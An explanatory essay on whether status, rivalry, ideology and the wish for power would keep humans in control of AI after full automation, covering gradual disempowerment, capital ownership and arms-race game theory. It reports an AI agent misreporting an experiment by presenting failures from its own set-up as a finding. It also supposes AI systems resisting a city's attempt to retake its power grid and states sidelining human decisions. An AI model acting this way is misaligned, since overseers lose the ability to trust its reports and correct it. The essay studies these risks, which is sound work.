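# Would human motives other than economic gain keep people in conflict, or in control of AI, after automation?

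## What the question asks

If AI systems do all economically useful work, nobody will need a job to live, but people may still want things that wages can't buy. They may want to outrank their neighbours, take revenge, see their religion or party prevail, or be the ones who make decisions. Writers on AI disagree about whether such motives would keep humans in control of AI, bring them into conflict with one another or with AI, or only leave them frustrated.

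In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander approached the problem by imagining a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Everyone connected with it wants something different. The inventor believes that technology can improve the human race. The workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a really big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for a comfortable retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a suburban mother wants a car to take her child to soccer practice.

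Alexander then replaces the people one at a time. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the best, replaces the inventor. Robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each replacement makes sense to a board that wants higher profits, and after all of them the company still serves its shareholders and the mother with the car. But an algorithm that runs a venture capital fund could then come to own the shares, and the batteries could go into trucks that carry raw materials. If the same thing happens everywhere, the economy can go on opening mines, building railways and making robots even though no person owns the companies or uses what they make. Alexander calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". He labels the exercise speculation and does not predict this outcome, because he expects superintelligence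 to arrive too abruptly for an economy to grow up around it.

The people in the battery company supplied its purposes as well as its labour. Profit is worth having only for what somebody means to do with it, and here the final ends were the yacht, the retirement and the drive to soccer practice. People could also resist. An inventor who cares about the human race may refuse to work on a weapon, and workers who think a product harmful may strike or leave. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists several such means of influence, including boycotts, strikes and choosing an employer for its values. It gives more weight to the influence people have without exercising it on purpose, because economies and states have needed human labour and thought to function.

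Automation can end all of this without changing what anybody wants. The inventor keeps his beliefs but no longer holds a position in which they could affect a battery.

Full automation here means that machines can do every economically useful task at lower cost than a person. The definition includes cost because a robot nurse that costs ten times a nurse's wage would not replace her. It uses the word "can" because people may turn down the cheaper option. A hospital might keep a human surgeon, or a ministry a human general, for reasons other than price, and whether they would is part of the dispute. The definition also leaves open who owns the machines, so full automation could come with a dividend for everyone or with mass destitution. The case where everyone has plenty is more revealing, because hunger is enough to explain why destitute people would fight.

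AI systems in late 2026 fall far short of this condition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning that it nearly matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That standard leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Progress is still fast. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, the share of the best agent's work that a client would accept rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026,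 according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

### The motives

A non-economic motive is a reason for acting other than a wish for income or goods. The inventor of the batteries has such a motive. The workers have an economic motive, since they want wages, but they want the wages for a non-economic reason. The chief executive is harder to classify. A yacht is a good, but he wants one bigger than other people's, so he would not get what he wants if every chief executive had the same yacht.

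One motive other than economic gain is status, or rank in the eyes of others. Economists call status a positional good because its value depends on having more of it than someone else, so no amount of production can make it plentiful for everyone. States seek it too, and a government may pay for a moon landing largely for prestige.

Rivalry is narrower than the wish for standing because it aims at a particular opponent, and a rival may accept a loss if the other side loses more. Revenge responds to a past injury. Money has sometimes settled it, as in societies where a killer's kin paid compensation to the victim's. Such a payment presumably soothes less when it costs the payer almost nothing, as might happen if all sides were very wealthy. Ideology is a conviction about how people in general should live, including those who don't share it, so it is hard to satisfy in private. Kulveit and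 colleagues note that ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide, but add that even then the systems involved still relied on humans, which left people some influence and limited how long a system could neglect their basic needs.

Another motive is the wish to be in charge. In the comments under Alexander's post, one reader guessed that people who no longer had to work for pay would turn to art and new skills. Another, who signed as Leonard, replied, "What people want once they get everything else is power." His evidence was the number of safe, well-fed people who go out to protest. That is weak evidence, and a third reader dismissed it as tribal mudslinging, but much of the argument about control depends on the motive he named. This motive has two forms that are easy to confuse. Some people want to run their own lives, which everybody could in principle do at once. Others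 want to run other people's lives, and the opportunities for that are limited, much as first places are.

Security is a borderline case. A government that arms because it fears its neighbour is not seeking income, so its motive is strictly non-economic. But much of what people guard is property, and they would have little reason to fear for it if abundance made it hardly worth stealing. States could still fear for their independence, and citizens for their lives, even with no dispute over goods, and each side's precautions can look to the other like preparations for an attack. Security is also unusual among these motives because it can lead people to give up control to AI. A general who fears an attack may prefer to hand the air defences to a system that reacts faster than he does, even if pride would make him want to give the orders himself.

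### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the recognised right to decide, which an owner, a voter and a minister all have. Effective control is the power to change what happens, with or without that right. A private secretary who chooses which letters reach the king may have a good deal of effective control but no formal control.

The distinction resembles an earlier one in the economics of organisations. In the 1990s Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their theory real authority depends on who has the information. A superior who knows far less than her subordinate about the options will mostly approve what he proposes, since her right to refuse is of little use if she cannot tell when to use it. A subordinate with real authority shows more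 initiative, but the superior loses some control. Aghion and Tirole also examine conditions that affect how much real authority a subordinate has, including overload, urgent decisions and lenient rules.

Overload and urgency look like bigger problems for a superior when the subordinates are AI agents, which can work in large numbers and faster than any manager can follow. OpenAI says that people there still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. That is formal control, but how effective it is depends on whether those people can judge the agents' work.

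A small incident at Epoch AI illustrates such judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed those models so little text to work with that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them. Epoch's staff spotted the mistake, presumably because they run such experiments themselves. A manager with full authority to decide but without that knowledge might well have approved a false result.

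People can delegate work without losing control of it. A shopkeeper who leaves the business to a manager for a year still has effective control if she would notice trouble and could dismiss him. The test is whether the outcome would have been different if she had wanted it to be. For a whole society, the test is whether most people would get a different outcome if they came to want one. This is harder to check because no single person's change of mind moves an economy or a state.

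### Three separate questions

This question contains three separate ones. Would non-economic motives last under full automation? Would they give humans effective control? Would they produce conflict? The answers can differ, and arguments on this subject go wrong when they treat an answer to one as an answer to another. A tempting mistake is to infer that people will always be in charge because they will always want to be.

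If two nations have hated each other for generations and have handed their armies to AI systems they no longer control, whether they go to war depends on the systems rather than on how their people feel. The systems might keep a truce that both peoples detest, or fight on for years after the two peoples have reconciled.

Suppose instead that both governments keep full control of their machines. They can still go to war over which of them ranks higher, and machines that follow orders would not keep the war smaller than the two leaderships want. Human control of AI therefore doesn't guarantee peace among humans. Lasting rivalry also need not lead to war, since people might compete bitterly over gardens, chess ratings and seats on the parish council while courts and elections still control the machines and nobody is harmed.

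Even a population with little ambition left might keep effective control of AI for a long time if engineers had built the systems to ask for instructions and follow them, much as an honest trustee can serve an heir who takes no interest in money. That control might not survive if the systems were dishonest, and people who never checked on them would be unlikely to notice.

"Conflict" covers struggles among humans and between humans and AIs, from sabotage to open war, but not competition under rules that all sides accept. People who have effective control of their machines can switch them off or redirect them, so they have little reason to fight them, but they still have all the usual reasons to fight one another. A fight with an AI system starts after people have lost some control of it. For example, a city might try to take back its power grid from software that has instructions to keep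 the grid running and treats the attempt as a fault to correct. People who act early on the wish to be in charge may keep a decision in human hands, but if they act late, that wish becomes a reason to attack something that may be stronger than they are.

There are three broad views on these questions, and all of them assume that the motives will last. Some people argue that human wants will keep humans in charge, because companies exist to meet demand and people ultimately own them, so machines will keep serving whatever people still want. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep their wants but lose control through gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. Others think people will remain rivals even when most things are plentiful, because there will still be few top positions, and that they will keep fighting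 over status, beliefs and old grievances regardless of who or what does the work.

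## The view that human wants will keep humans in charge

People who expect human wants to keep humans in charge start from the premise that somebody has to buy products such as batteries. Alexander set out their reasoning in his Slate Star Codex post before explaining what worried him about it.

### The chain of demand and ownership

In an economy with people but no companies, the first company has to sell to people. A second company can then supply the first, a third can supply the second, and so on indefinitely. A firm that makes drill bits for lithium mines may never sell to the public, but it has customers only because people want cars. Ownership works the same way. People fund the first company, and if it buys shares in others, people indirectly own those too. Alexander calls humans the "stockholders of last resort", although he adds in brackets, "is this right?"

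Automated firms could end up trading only with one another by accident, but nobody has a reason to pay for such a closed loop. People can also keep directing most of the economy if a small part of it serves aims that no living person holds. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who endows an automated charity to fund mathematics research. If the charity holds 0.1% of the money, it directs roughly 0.1% of the economy, and people direct the rest.

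He has doubts because the chain of companies could be long. Each might serve its immediate customer slightly imperfectly, and after a hundred layers the errors could add up to something no person wants. He mentions a proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to travel between the two markets. He could not say which human need that would serve.

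Alexander gives no numbers for this. If each layer preserves 99% of what the layer below it wants, and the losses compound, a hundred layers preserve about 37%. If each preserves 99.9%, a hundred layers preserve about 90%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the small loss at each layer, which nobody has measured. The errors may also partly cancel out.

Prices also correct some of these faults. If drivers stop buying electric cars, battery orders fall, then lithium orders, and eventually the company that makes drill bits for the lithium mines has to find other customers or close. This works well when buyers can notice a fault and refuse to pay for it, but badly when the harm falls on somebody else, such as a village downstream of a mine.

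Governments deal with such harms by regulating companies, and Alexander thought automated companies would be much harder to regulate. He describes a ride-hailing app that has no staff, takes payment in Bitcoin and pays a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running unless the police also arrested every driver and passenger. Human demand for rides would keep the company going against the government's wishes.

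### Living without wages

Customers need money, and full automation could take away most people's wages. One scenario in which people still have money to spend is called the Autofac Era, after a 1955 Philip K. Dick story about self-replicating factories that endlessly deliver consumer goods. In the scenario, AI takes over nearly all mental work and then nearly all physical work, and many successful companies have only one to three people, who set the machines' goals. Governments invest in these companies and use the returns to pay everybody a basic income, partly to keep people spending and partly to prevent a revolt. Most people live in what would now count as luxury but feel poor because other people are trillionaires.

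In the Autofac Era scenario, people stay in charge because the machines have no wishes of their own and act only when someone gives them a purpose. Human control follows almost directly from this premise. The scenario ends after perhaps five to ten years, when somebody builds AI with motives of its own.

The scenario is also wrong to assume that the economy would collapse if most people had no money to spend. The rich could spend the same money on palaces and rockets, or invest it in more machines. A whole supply chain can serve a single rich consumer, such as a chief executive who wants a bigger yacht, so ordinary people can't assume that anyone will pay them just to keep them shopping.

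In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more optimistic about how widely the wealth will spread. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work as soon as possible, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there. They expect wages to collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, while most people become much richer from investments, rents and government payments. Their comparison is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

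Barnett and colleagues answer the worry that the rich would keep everything by pointing out that, over the past century, developed countries have raised public social spending from less than 10% of national income to between 15% and 35%. Rich people would presumably have stopped this if they could, so Barnett and colleagues infer that the rich have little political power. That is reasonable evidence about the past century, but governments then needed the labour and taxes of the people they were supporting. Full automation would remove that need, so the trend may not continue.

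Qatar shows that a small population can live very comfortably on work done by others. But it is a poor example of a population staying in control, because Qatar is a monarchy and its citizens cannot vote the emir out.

For this reason, it may matter how people receive the money. In a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, worried about people who depend on a government cheque. People can now sell their labour whoever wins an election, but if they could no longer do so, a new government could cut off their only income. Imas thought it safer to give everyone shares, which they would hold as property. But he and Patel noted that somebody would have to choose the shares, and the companies that look dominant now may be worthless later.

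### Goods that have to come from a person

People might also keep earning money from one another. Some goods are human-intrinsic, meaning that a human must provide them for buyers to get what they want. For example, someone who wants to hear a human violinist could not get that from a robot, even if the robot played as well as any person.

The economist Philip Trammell examines how much these goods could matter in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He is interested in labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, land and other capital. In his simplest model people consume an amount K of machine-made goods and an amount L of human-made goods, and their satisfaction is

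u(K, L) = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ).

The first part can never exceed 10 and the second can never exceed 1. People in this model can live very well without human-made goods such as concerts, which never add much to their lives. Even so, if machines multiply without limit and the supply of human work stays fixed, labour's share rises towards 100%.

This is because prices depend on what one more unit is worth. One more machine-made good adds 10e⁻ᴷ to satisfaction, one more human-made good adds e⁻ᴸ, and prices are proportional to these amounts. If L stays at 1, human-made goods account for about 9% of all spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then everyone has so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing, while human concerts are as scarce as before.

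In general, labour keeps its share of spending only if people tire of machine-made goods fast enough as those goods become more plentiful. If the quantity of machine-made goods doubles and the value of one more of them falls by more than half, spending on them shrinks relative to spending on human work, and labour's share rises. If the value falls by exactly half, the shares stay the same, and if it falls by less than half, labour's share falls.

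Trammell doubts that human wants will keep humans in charge, mainly because machines can invent new things for people to want. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and telephones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as people gained many other drinks to choose from, even though only its maker could supply the original.

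Limited time could also reduce demand for human services. People who spend an evening at a human concert give up whatever machines could offer instead, and if the machine entertainment is good enough, they may decline the concert even when it is free. Trammell notes that he would pay not to watch most films. Appetite is limited too, so eating a dinner cooked by a person means giving up a healthier and tastier one made by a machine.

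Rivalry could push spending towards machines as well. If the larger army nearly always wins, another thousand robot soldiers are worth having however many each side already has, though in some wars or lawsuits extra resources stop making a difference once both sides have plenty. Rich people who compete for status might bid for human servants and performers, or compete over who owns the most productive machines. In principle, two people racing to own the most capital could drive labour's share of income to zero, so the human desire for status may do nothing for human workers.

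Trammell concludes that human-intrinsic goods will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income but not reverse it. Wages need not become tiny even if labour's share does. In a model by Restrepo (2025), labour's share falls to zero because the economy keeps growing while wages level off at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects human work to hold up better. He points to what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the person providing the service. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Imas also notes that the share of American workers who farm fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now, because people who can afford enough food spend their extra income on other things. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri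 attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend disproportionately on education, restaurant meals and entertainment.

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested one reason for this by asking people to bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when there were many. For an AI-made print, the increase was 21%. Bidders seem to have felt that AI could always make another one. This supports the idea that human origin helps make a thing feel scarce. But the bidders were choosing among ordinary prints and did not have to give up something much better to get the human-made one.

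Imas claims only that labour's share won't fall to zero, not that it will stay where it is. He notes that education, care, hospitality and similar work employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Trammell replied under the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that today's far richer societies still spend almost nothing on them. Imas told Patel that performers are the wrong comparison and doctors a better one, because a machine could do the paperwork and the diagnosis while the patient pays extra for a person to explain the result.

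That reply widens the category but makes the figure of 50 million harder to interpret. Many nurses and teachers have jobs because no machine can yet do the work, and nobody knows how many of their patients and pupils would still choose a person if a machine could do the work better. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data, and proposed asking people what they would pay to keep a human in each part of a job.

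If he is right, most people will end up working in the relational sector. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, looks for precedents among people whose standing came from whom they knew, and doesn't much like what she finds. At Versailles, the duc de Saint-Simon spent years on disputes such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. In an American city in the 1980s, wealthy women who didn't need to work sat on charity boards and raised money from their friends, and one said the "illusion of being useful" satisfied her. In the working-class West End of Boston in the 1950s, people had warm and lasting friendships, but they bullied boys who did too well at school.

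Collier argues that paid work lets people earn respect for what they do, including from strangers. When respect depends instead on belonging to a group, she argues, members spend a great deal of effort deciding who belongs and how they should behave. Two of her cases bear directly on control. Saint-Simon resented Louis XIV partly because the king had handed the government to talented commoners, so the nobles were fighting over precedence in a state that other people ran. When Boston decided to demolish the West End, its residents repeatedly failed to organise against the plan because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead them, and they lost the neighbourhood. Her cases are not close matches for full automation, since the courtiers inherited centuries of feudal custom and the West Enders were poor.

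### An economy a hundred times larger

Human-made goods could affect people's incomes and their influence differently. For example, an economy has total spending of 100, of which 10 goes on goods that have to come from a person. Automation then raises total spending to 10,000 while the population stays the same. If human-made goods keep their 10% share, the people who provide them earn 1,000 between them, a hundred times as much as before. If the share falls to 0.1%, they earn 10, the same as before automation.

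Wages make up roughly 60% of national income today, so total wages in the small economy, including those of other workers, might have been 60, mostly for work that machines later take over. If human-made goods keep their share, total wages rise from 60 to 1,000, and many people can make a living by working for one another. If the share drops to 0.1%, total wages fall to 10, and most people need dividends or government payments. Those payments could be generous, because the owners of the machines and land receive 9,990.

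The effect on influence is much smaller. Suppose every musician, barista and human therapist goes on strike. In the first case a tenth of the economy stops, and in the second a thousandth. In both, the power stations, farms and armies would keep running because they don't need people. The strikers would mostly deprive one another, and any rich customers, of their services. Workers would therefore have little influence over the machines in either case, despite the hundredfold difference in income.

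The 10% share may also be hard to maintain. Patel pointed out that people who sell services to one another will also buy machine-made goods, while automated factories don't need human baristas. Money therefore leaves the human economy unless people receive some of the machines' earnings.

People could have more influence as buyers than they have as workers, because together they might direct all 10,000. But each person's influence would depend on what they own, so an economy could faithfully serve human wants and still serve almost entirely the wants of a few people. Trammell asked Patel to consider two equally rich people, one of whom eventually has enough while the other always wants more, perhaps to explore the universe. The second saves more and in the long run owns most of the wealth, so most of the economy serves that person's wants. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel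 add the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that large fortunes also earn higher returns, partly because their owners can hire better managers.

### Customers, owners and control

Even the owners of capital might lose their position. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares humanity with the European landowners of the eighteenth century. They dominated politics and held most of the capital, and industry needed enormous investment, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. Most of the growth came from new kinds of business, such as railways and steelworks, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landowners who kept their estates could therefore grow richer every year while their share of total wealth shrank.

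Small losses can produce this result. If existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth in each round of growth and newcomers capture 1%, the original owners' share shrinks by 1% each time. After about 69 rounds they hold less than half. Beren thinks owners today capture far less than 99%, probably under half, and that rapid growth would make the rounds come faster. He expects people to live better than they do now while their share of the economy falls towards zero.

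However, the newcomers of the Industrial Revolution were people, who could legally own factories. For humans as a whole to lose their share, AI systems would have to accumulate their own property, either because the law came to allow it or because people stopped enforcing the law. One reader commented on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. That is a fair objection to any claim that the nobility lost their money, but these heirs are rich without having any special say in government, which is close to what Beren predicts for everyone.

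Another reader made a better objection. If engineers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their owners want, human owners would resemble aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with a matching share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them, and they could keep their place as the economy grew. If this is right, Beren's conclusion doesn't follow. But the owners would then owe their position to the reliability of their machines, and wanting things and holding shares would not have been enough without it.

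Shareholders formally control a company but have little effective control over how it is run. Someone who holds an index fund owns a tiny share of hundreds of companies and can't follow what any of them is doing. Beren says that investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses by managers, and he expects them to prevent even less when the managers are AI systems that think faster and know more.

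Customers effectively control some of what companies make. If nobody wants green cars, even fully automated companies will stop making them. But a shopper can't use her purchases to decide how courts treat defendants or whether her country builds an autonomous army, because courts and armies aren't products she chooses between. She needs political power for that. Many countries reserve jobs such as legislator, judge and juror for humans, and those rules might protect her for a time. Trammell told Patel that he regarded them as "transitional", since political systems run by AI would probably outcompete the others once the AI-run systems became much more efficient.

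Property depends on political power too. As *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out, owning something often just means having an entry in a database that a state is able and willing to enforce. People now run the registries, courts and police. If AI systems take over that work, a shareholder's claim will be worth something only as long as those systems enforce it. Human ownership therefore can't guarantee human control of AI, because it would already depend on that control.

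## The view that human wants will survive but stop steering

If property rights depend on the courts and registries that enforce them, human control depends on why those institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people largely because they needed people to do the work. Their argument is compatible with nearly everything the optimists assume about motives. After automation, people may still want yachts, victory and a say in how their country is run, but these wants would no longer affect what happens.

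### The argument in six steps

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this. Markets also sustain a large trade in trafficked people because some buyers want it.

Kulveit and colleagues separate deliberate influence, such as votes and boycotts, from the unintended influence people have because they are needed. A factory that needs workers has to leave them fit enough to work the next day, and an army that needs recruits can't treat their home towns too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this unintended influence because nobody has ever lived without it.

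The third step is that both kinds of influence weaken once the systems need less human labour and thought. This is obvious for unintended influence, but much of the power of deliberate influence comes from the same need. A strike hurts an employer only if he needs the strikers. Boycotters need money to withhold, and most people get theirs from wages. Even a vote counts partly because police officers, clerks and taxpayers might refuse to cooperate with a government that ignored the result.

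Fourth, AI would follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. If a company can profit by making a game addictive, an AI could work out how to do it faster than human designers and might have fewer scruples. Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence, which can be used to make more money. Finally, if all the systems drift away from human interests together, people end up disempowered, meaning they can't command resources or influence outcomes to any meaningful degree. Kulveit and colleagues think this could go far enough to threaten human survival.

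The argument depends mostly on its third step, which nobody can test directly because no society has ever run without human labour. The nearest cases are rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources rather than from taxing their people's work. It is therefore unclear how far institutions treat people well because they need them, and how far because of law, habit or affection. Rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, but this is limited evidence against the argument, because pensioners vote and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves.

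### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers get their money by working. Someone in a rich town can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted to be paid, and because she has a job too. Earlier machines didn't end this cycle of working and spending. A calculator took over arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate, and AI could take over that decision too.

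The circle can break even if no company wants it to. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Experts take years to train, but a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. Employers must also follow wage and safety rules for human staff, while few such rules cover software. Expectations can also speed up this shift. If students think machines will soon read X-rays, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals short of radiologists will have another reason to buy the machines.

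Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

Suppose a family's income rises tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold. Its share of the economy falls to a hundredth of what it was. If prices stay the same, the family lives far better than before and loses only relative influence. But AI-run firms also need land, energy and raw materials. If their demand makes food and heating thirty times as expensive, the family can afford only a third as much of each as before, even if films and medical advice cost almost nothing.

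The milder result therefore turns into the worse one if the supply of necessities doesn't keep up with the machines' demand. A government could reserve farmland and power stations for human use if it still had a reason to.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art. They compare ideas to living things that spread with varying success. Some ideas, such as a good recipe or a way of settling feuds, help the people who hold them, while others exploit their holders. Until now both kinds have needed human hosts. A sect that ordered its members to starve would soon die out, and a nation with a ruinous creed would tend to lose to neighbours with a less ruinous one. This limited the harm ideas could do, but only loosely, since some creeds killed a great many people before they faded.

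AI systems that write, recommend and argue could preserve and spread ideas without people. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the text companies used to train later models. People could then get similar behaviour from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, with a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading, so the case shows only that machines can help preserve a pattern of behaviour, not that they can do it alone.

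This matters for ideology as a motive. A movement normally ends when it loses all its human followers, but if AI systems had adopted its aims, it could go on publishing, raising money and perhaps fighting after those followers had lost interest. It could also demand things that few human followers would accept, such as an end to humanity. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that most people could become a resource in cultural battles that they barely understand.

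Tom Davidson, who criticised the argument in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), accepts that a group that preached death would no longer fall behind by killing off its own workers. But he expects it to fail to win people over, because they have strong instincts against dying and, he thinks, will own most of the wealth. He also expects the desire for status to protect people, because those whom AI exploits will do visibly badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing instead.

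Davidson's mechanism may not protect people reliably, because culture also shapes what they admire. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made little sense to many earlier societies. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, they may influence which lives people regard as flourishing. The mechanism works best for harms that anyone can see, such as addiction, and less well for a slow change in what people think is worth having.

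Culture can also flourish while its makers lose influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to illustrate what relative disempowerment could look like for human culture as a whole.

### The state

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states to be more responsive to their citizens. A state has reason to build schools when it needs skilled workers, and to extend political rights when it needs willing soldiers. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, these reasons would weaken.

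Even dictators need people, at least to staff the secret police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or can join it, and rulers who know this fear protests more. Machines, unlike soldiers, might fire whenever ordered to. AI surveillance could also detect an uprising before it began, which would take away the last resort of people whose votes no longer counted.

The wish to be in charge can therefore leave most people without influence. Human officials build factions, take bribes and sometimes refuse orders on principle. A ruler who wants control has good reason to replace them with AI systems, as long as he can control the systems. The ruler then gets the control he wanted, and the officials' wish for a say no longer affects what happens.

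Relative disempowerment in politics might be hard to see from outside. Elections would continue, crime might fall, and public services might improve. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, and other AI systems would carry the laws out. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat human decisions as a source of error or a security risk and stop accepting them. Citizens could then lose basic freedoms as well as influence.

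### Repairs that move the problem

The three systems might correct each other, but the connections between them can also do harm. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, yet the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both legislation and public attitudes.

Fixing one system can make people rely more on another. If automation ends wages, a government can tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. This deals with poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government also restricts AI propaganda to protect people from manipulation, it gains a say in what they read about the payments. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help limit that influence, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate voters.

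Kulveit and colleagues still propose measures of this kind: requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that would argue faithfully for the people they represent. They expect restrictions to be mainly stopgaps, because the more wealth a restriction prevents, the more a company gains by evading it. They write in their summary of the work that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

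The connections between systems could work in people's favour. Voters who control a government can protect their incomes, and people with secure incomes can pay for campaigns and newspapers. People start with a good deal of influence in all three systems, so their influence in each might help preserve it in the others. The argument therefore depends on a steady pressure against human influence, which comes from competition.

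### How rivalry gives control away

Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A government may see the danger in handing military planning to AI and do it anyway, because it expects its rival to do the same.

Suppose two countries, North and South, each have 50 units of influence over world affairs. If either hands its planning to AI, it takes 10 units from the other but loses 5 to the AI systems, because nobody fully controls what they do.

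| | South keeps people in charge | South hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps people in charge** | North 50, South 50 | North 40, South 55 |
| **North hands over** | North 55, South 40 | North 45, South 45 |

North does better if it hands over, no matter what South does, and the same is true of South. Both therefore hand over, and together they end up with 90 units instead of 100. The AI systems have the other 10, although neither country wanted them to have any.

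Davidson answers that the countries face this choice repeatedly, so they can agree to hold back and punish cheating. If the figures in the table repeat every year, a country that breaks the agreement gains 5 units in the first year. Its rival then hands over too, and the country that cheated has 5 fewer units in every later year than if it had kept the agreement. Two governments that want influence and care about the future can keep such a bargain if each can tell when the other is cheating.

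The bargain is harder to keep if the governments care about rank. Suppose each values a unit of lead over its rival as much as a unit of influence. A government that breaks the agreement now gains 5 units of influence and a lead of 15, or 20 in all, and loses 5 in each later year. The losses therefore take four years to cancel the gain, instead of one. A government that cared only about its lead would always break the agreement. Once both sides had handed over control to the machines, they would be level again, and that government wouldn't mind that the machines had taken a share of influence from each.

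Rivalry can undermine human control more thoroughly than greed does. Someone who wants wealth or influence for its own sake loses when AI systems take some of it, but someone who mainly wants to beat a neighbour doesn't, provided the neighbour gives up as much. A wish for revenge could have the same effect.

All this depends on the 5 units that leak to the machines. If AI systems did exactly what each government wanted, nothing would leak, and North and South would be in an ordinary arms race that left people in charge. Much of the published criticism is about whether anything would leak.

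### Would people notice?

Davidson thinks people would have time to respond to a gradual loss of control. An AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup might be over before anyone could resist, but a gradual loss would become easier to understand as it went on, and people could use AI to help them deal with it. He also thinks only a few parties would need to agree, since a few countries and companies lead the field.

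Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might notice and still fail to coordinate. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use some of the profit to influence laws and public opinion, which would make replacement easier and bring in more profit. Many voters would also see little to object to while the loss is only relative, because incomes may be rising and services improving. By the time the loss became absolute, everybody would have a strong reason to act but fewer ways to do so.

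### Would owners keep their capital?

Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as it stands. If neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition might push their pay down to their running costs. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50%. People wouldn't need to understand the new economy to keep up with it, since AI could invest their money for them.

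That last point partly answers Beren, but the owners would still depend on reliable machines and on a state that enforces their claims. If the state confiscated their savings, they would have no wages to fall back on.

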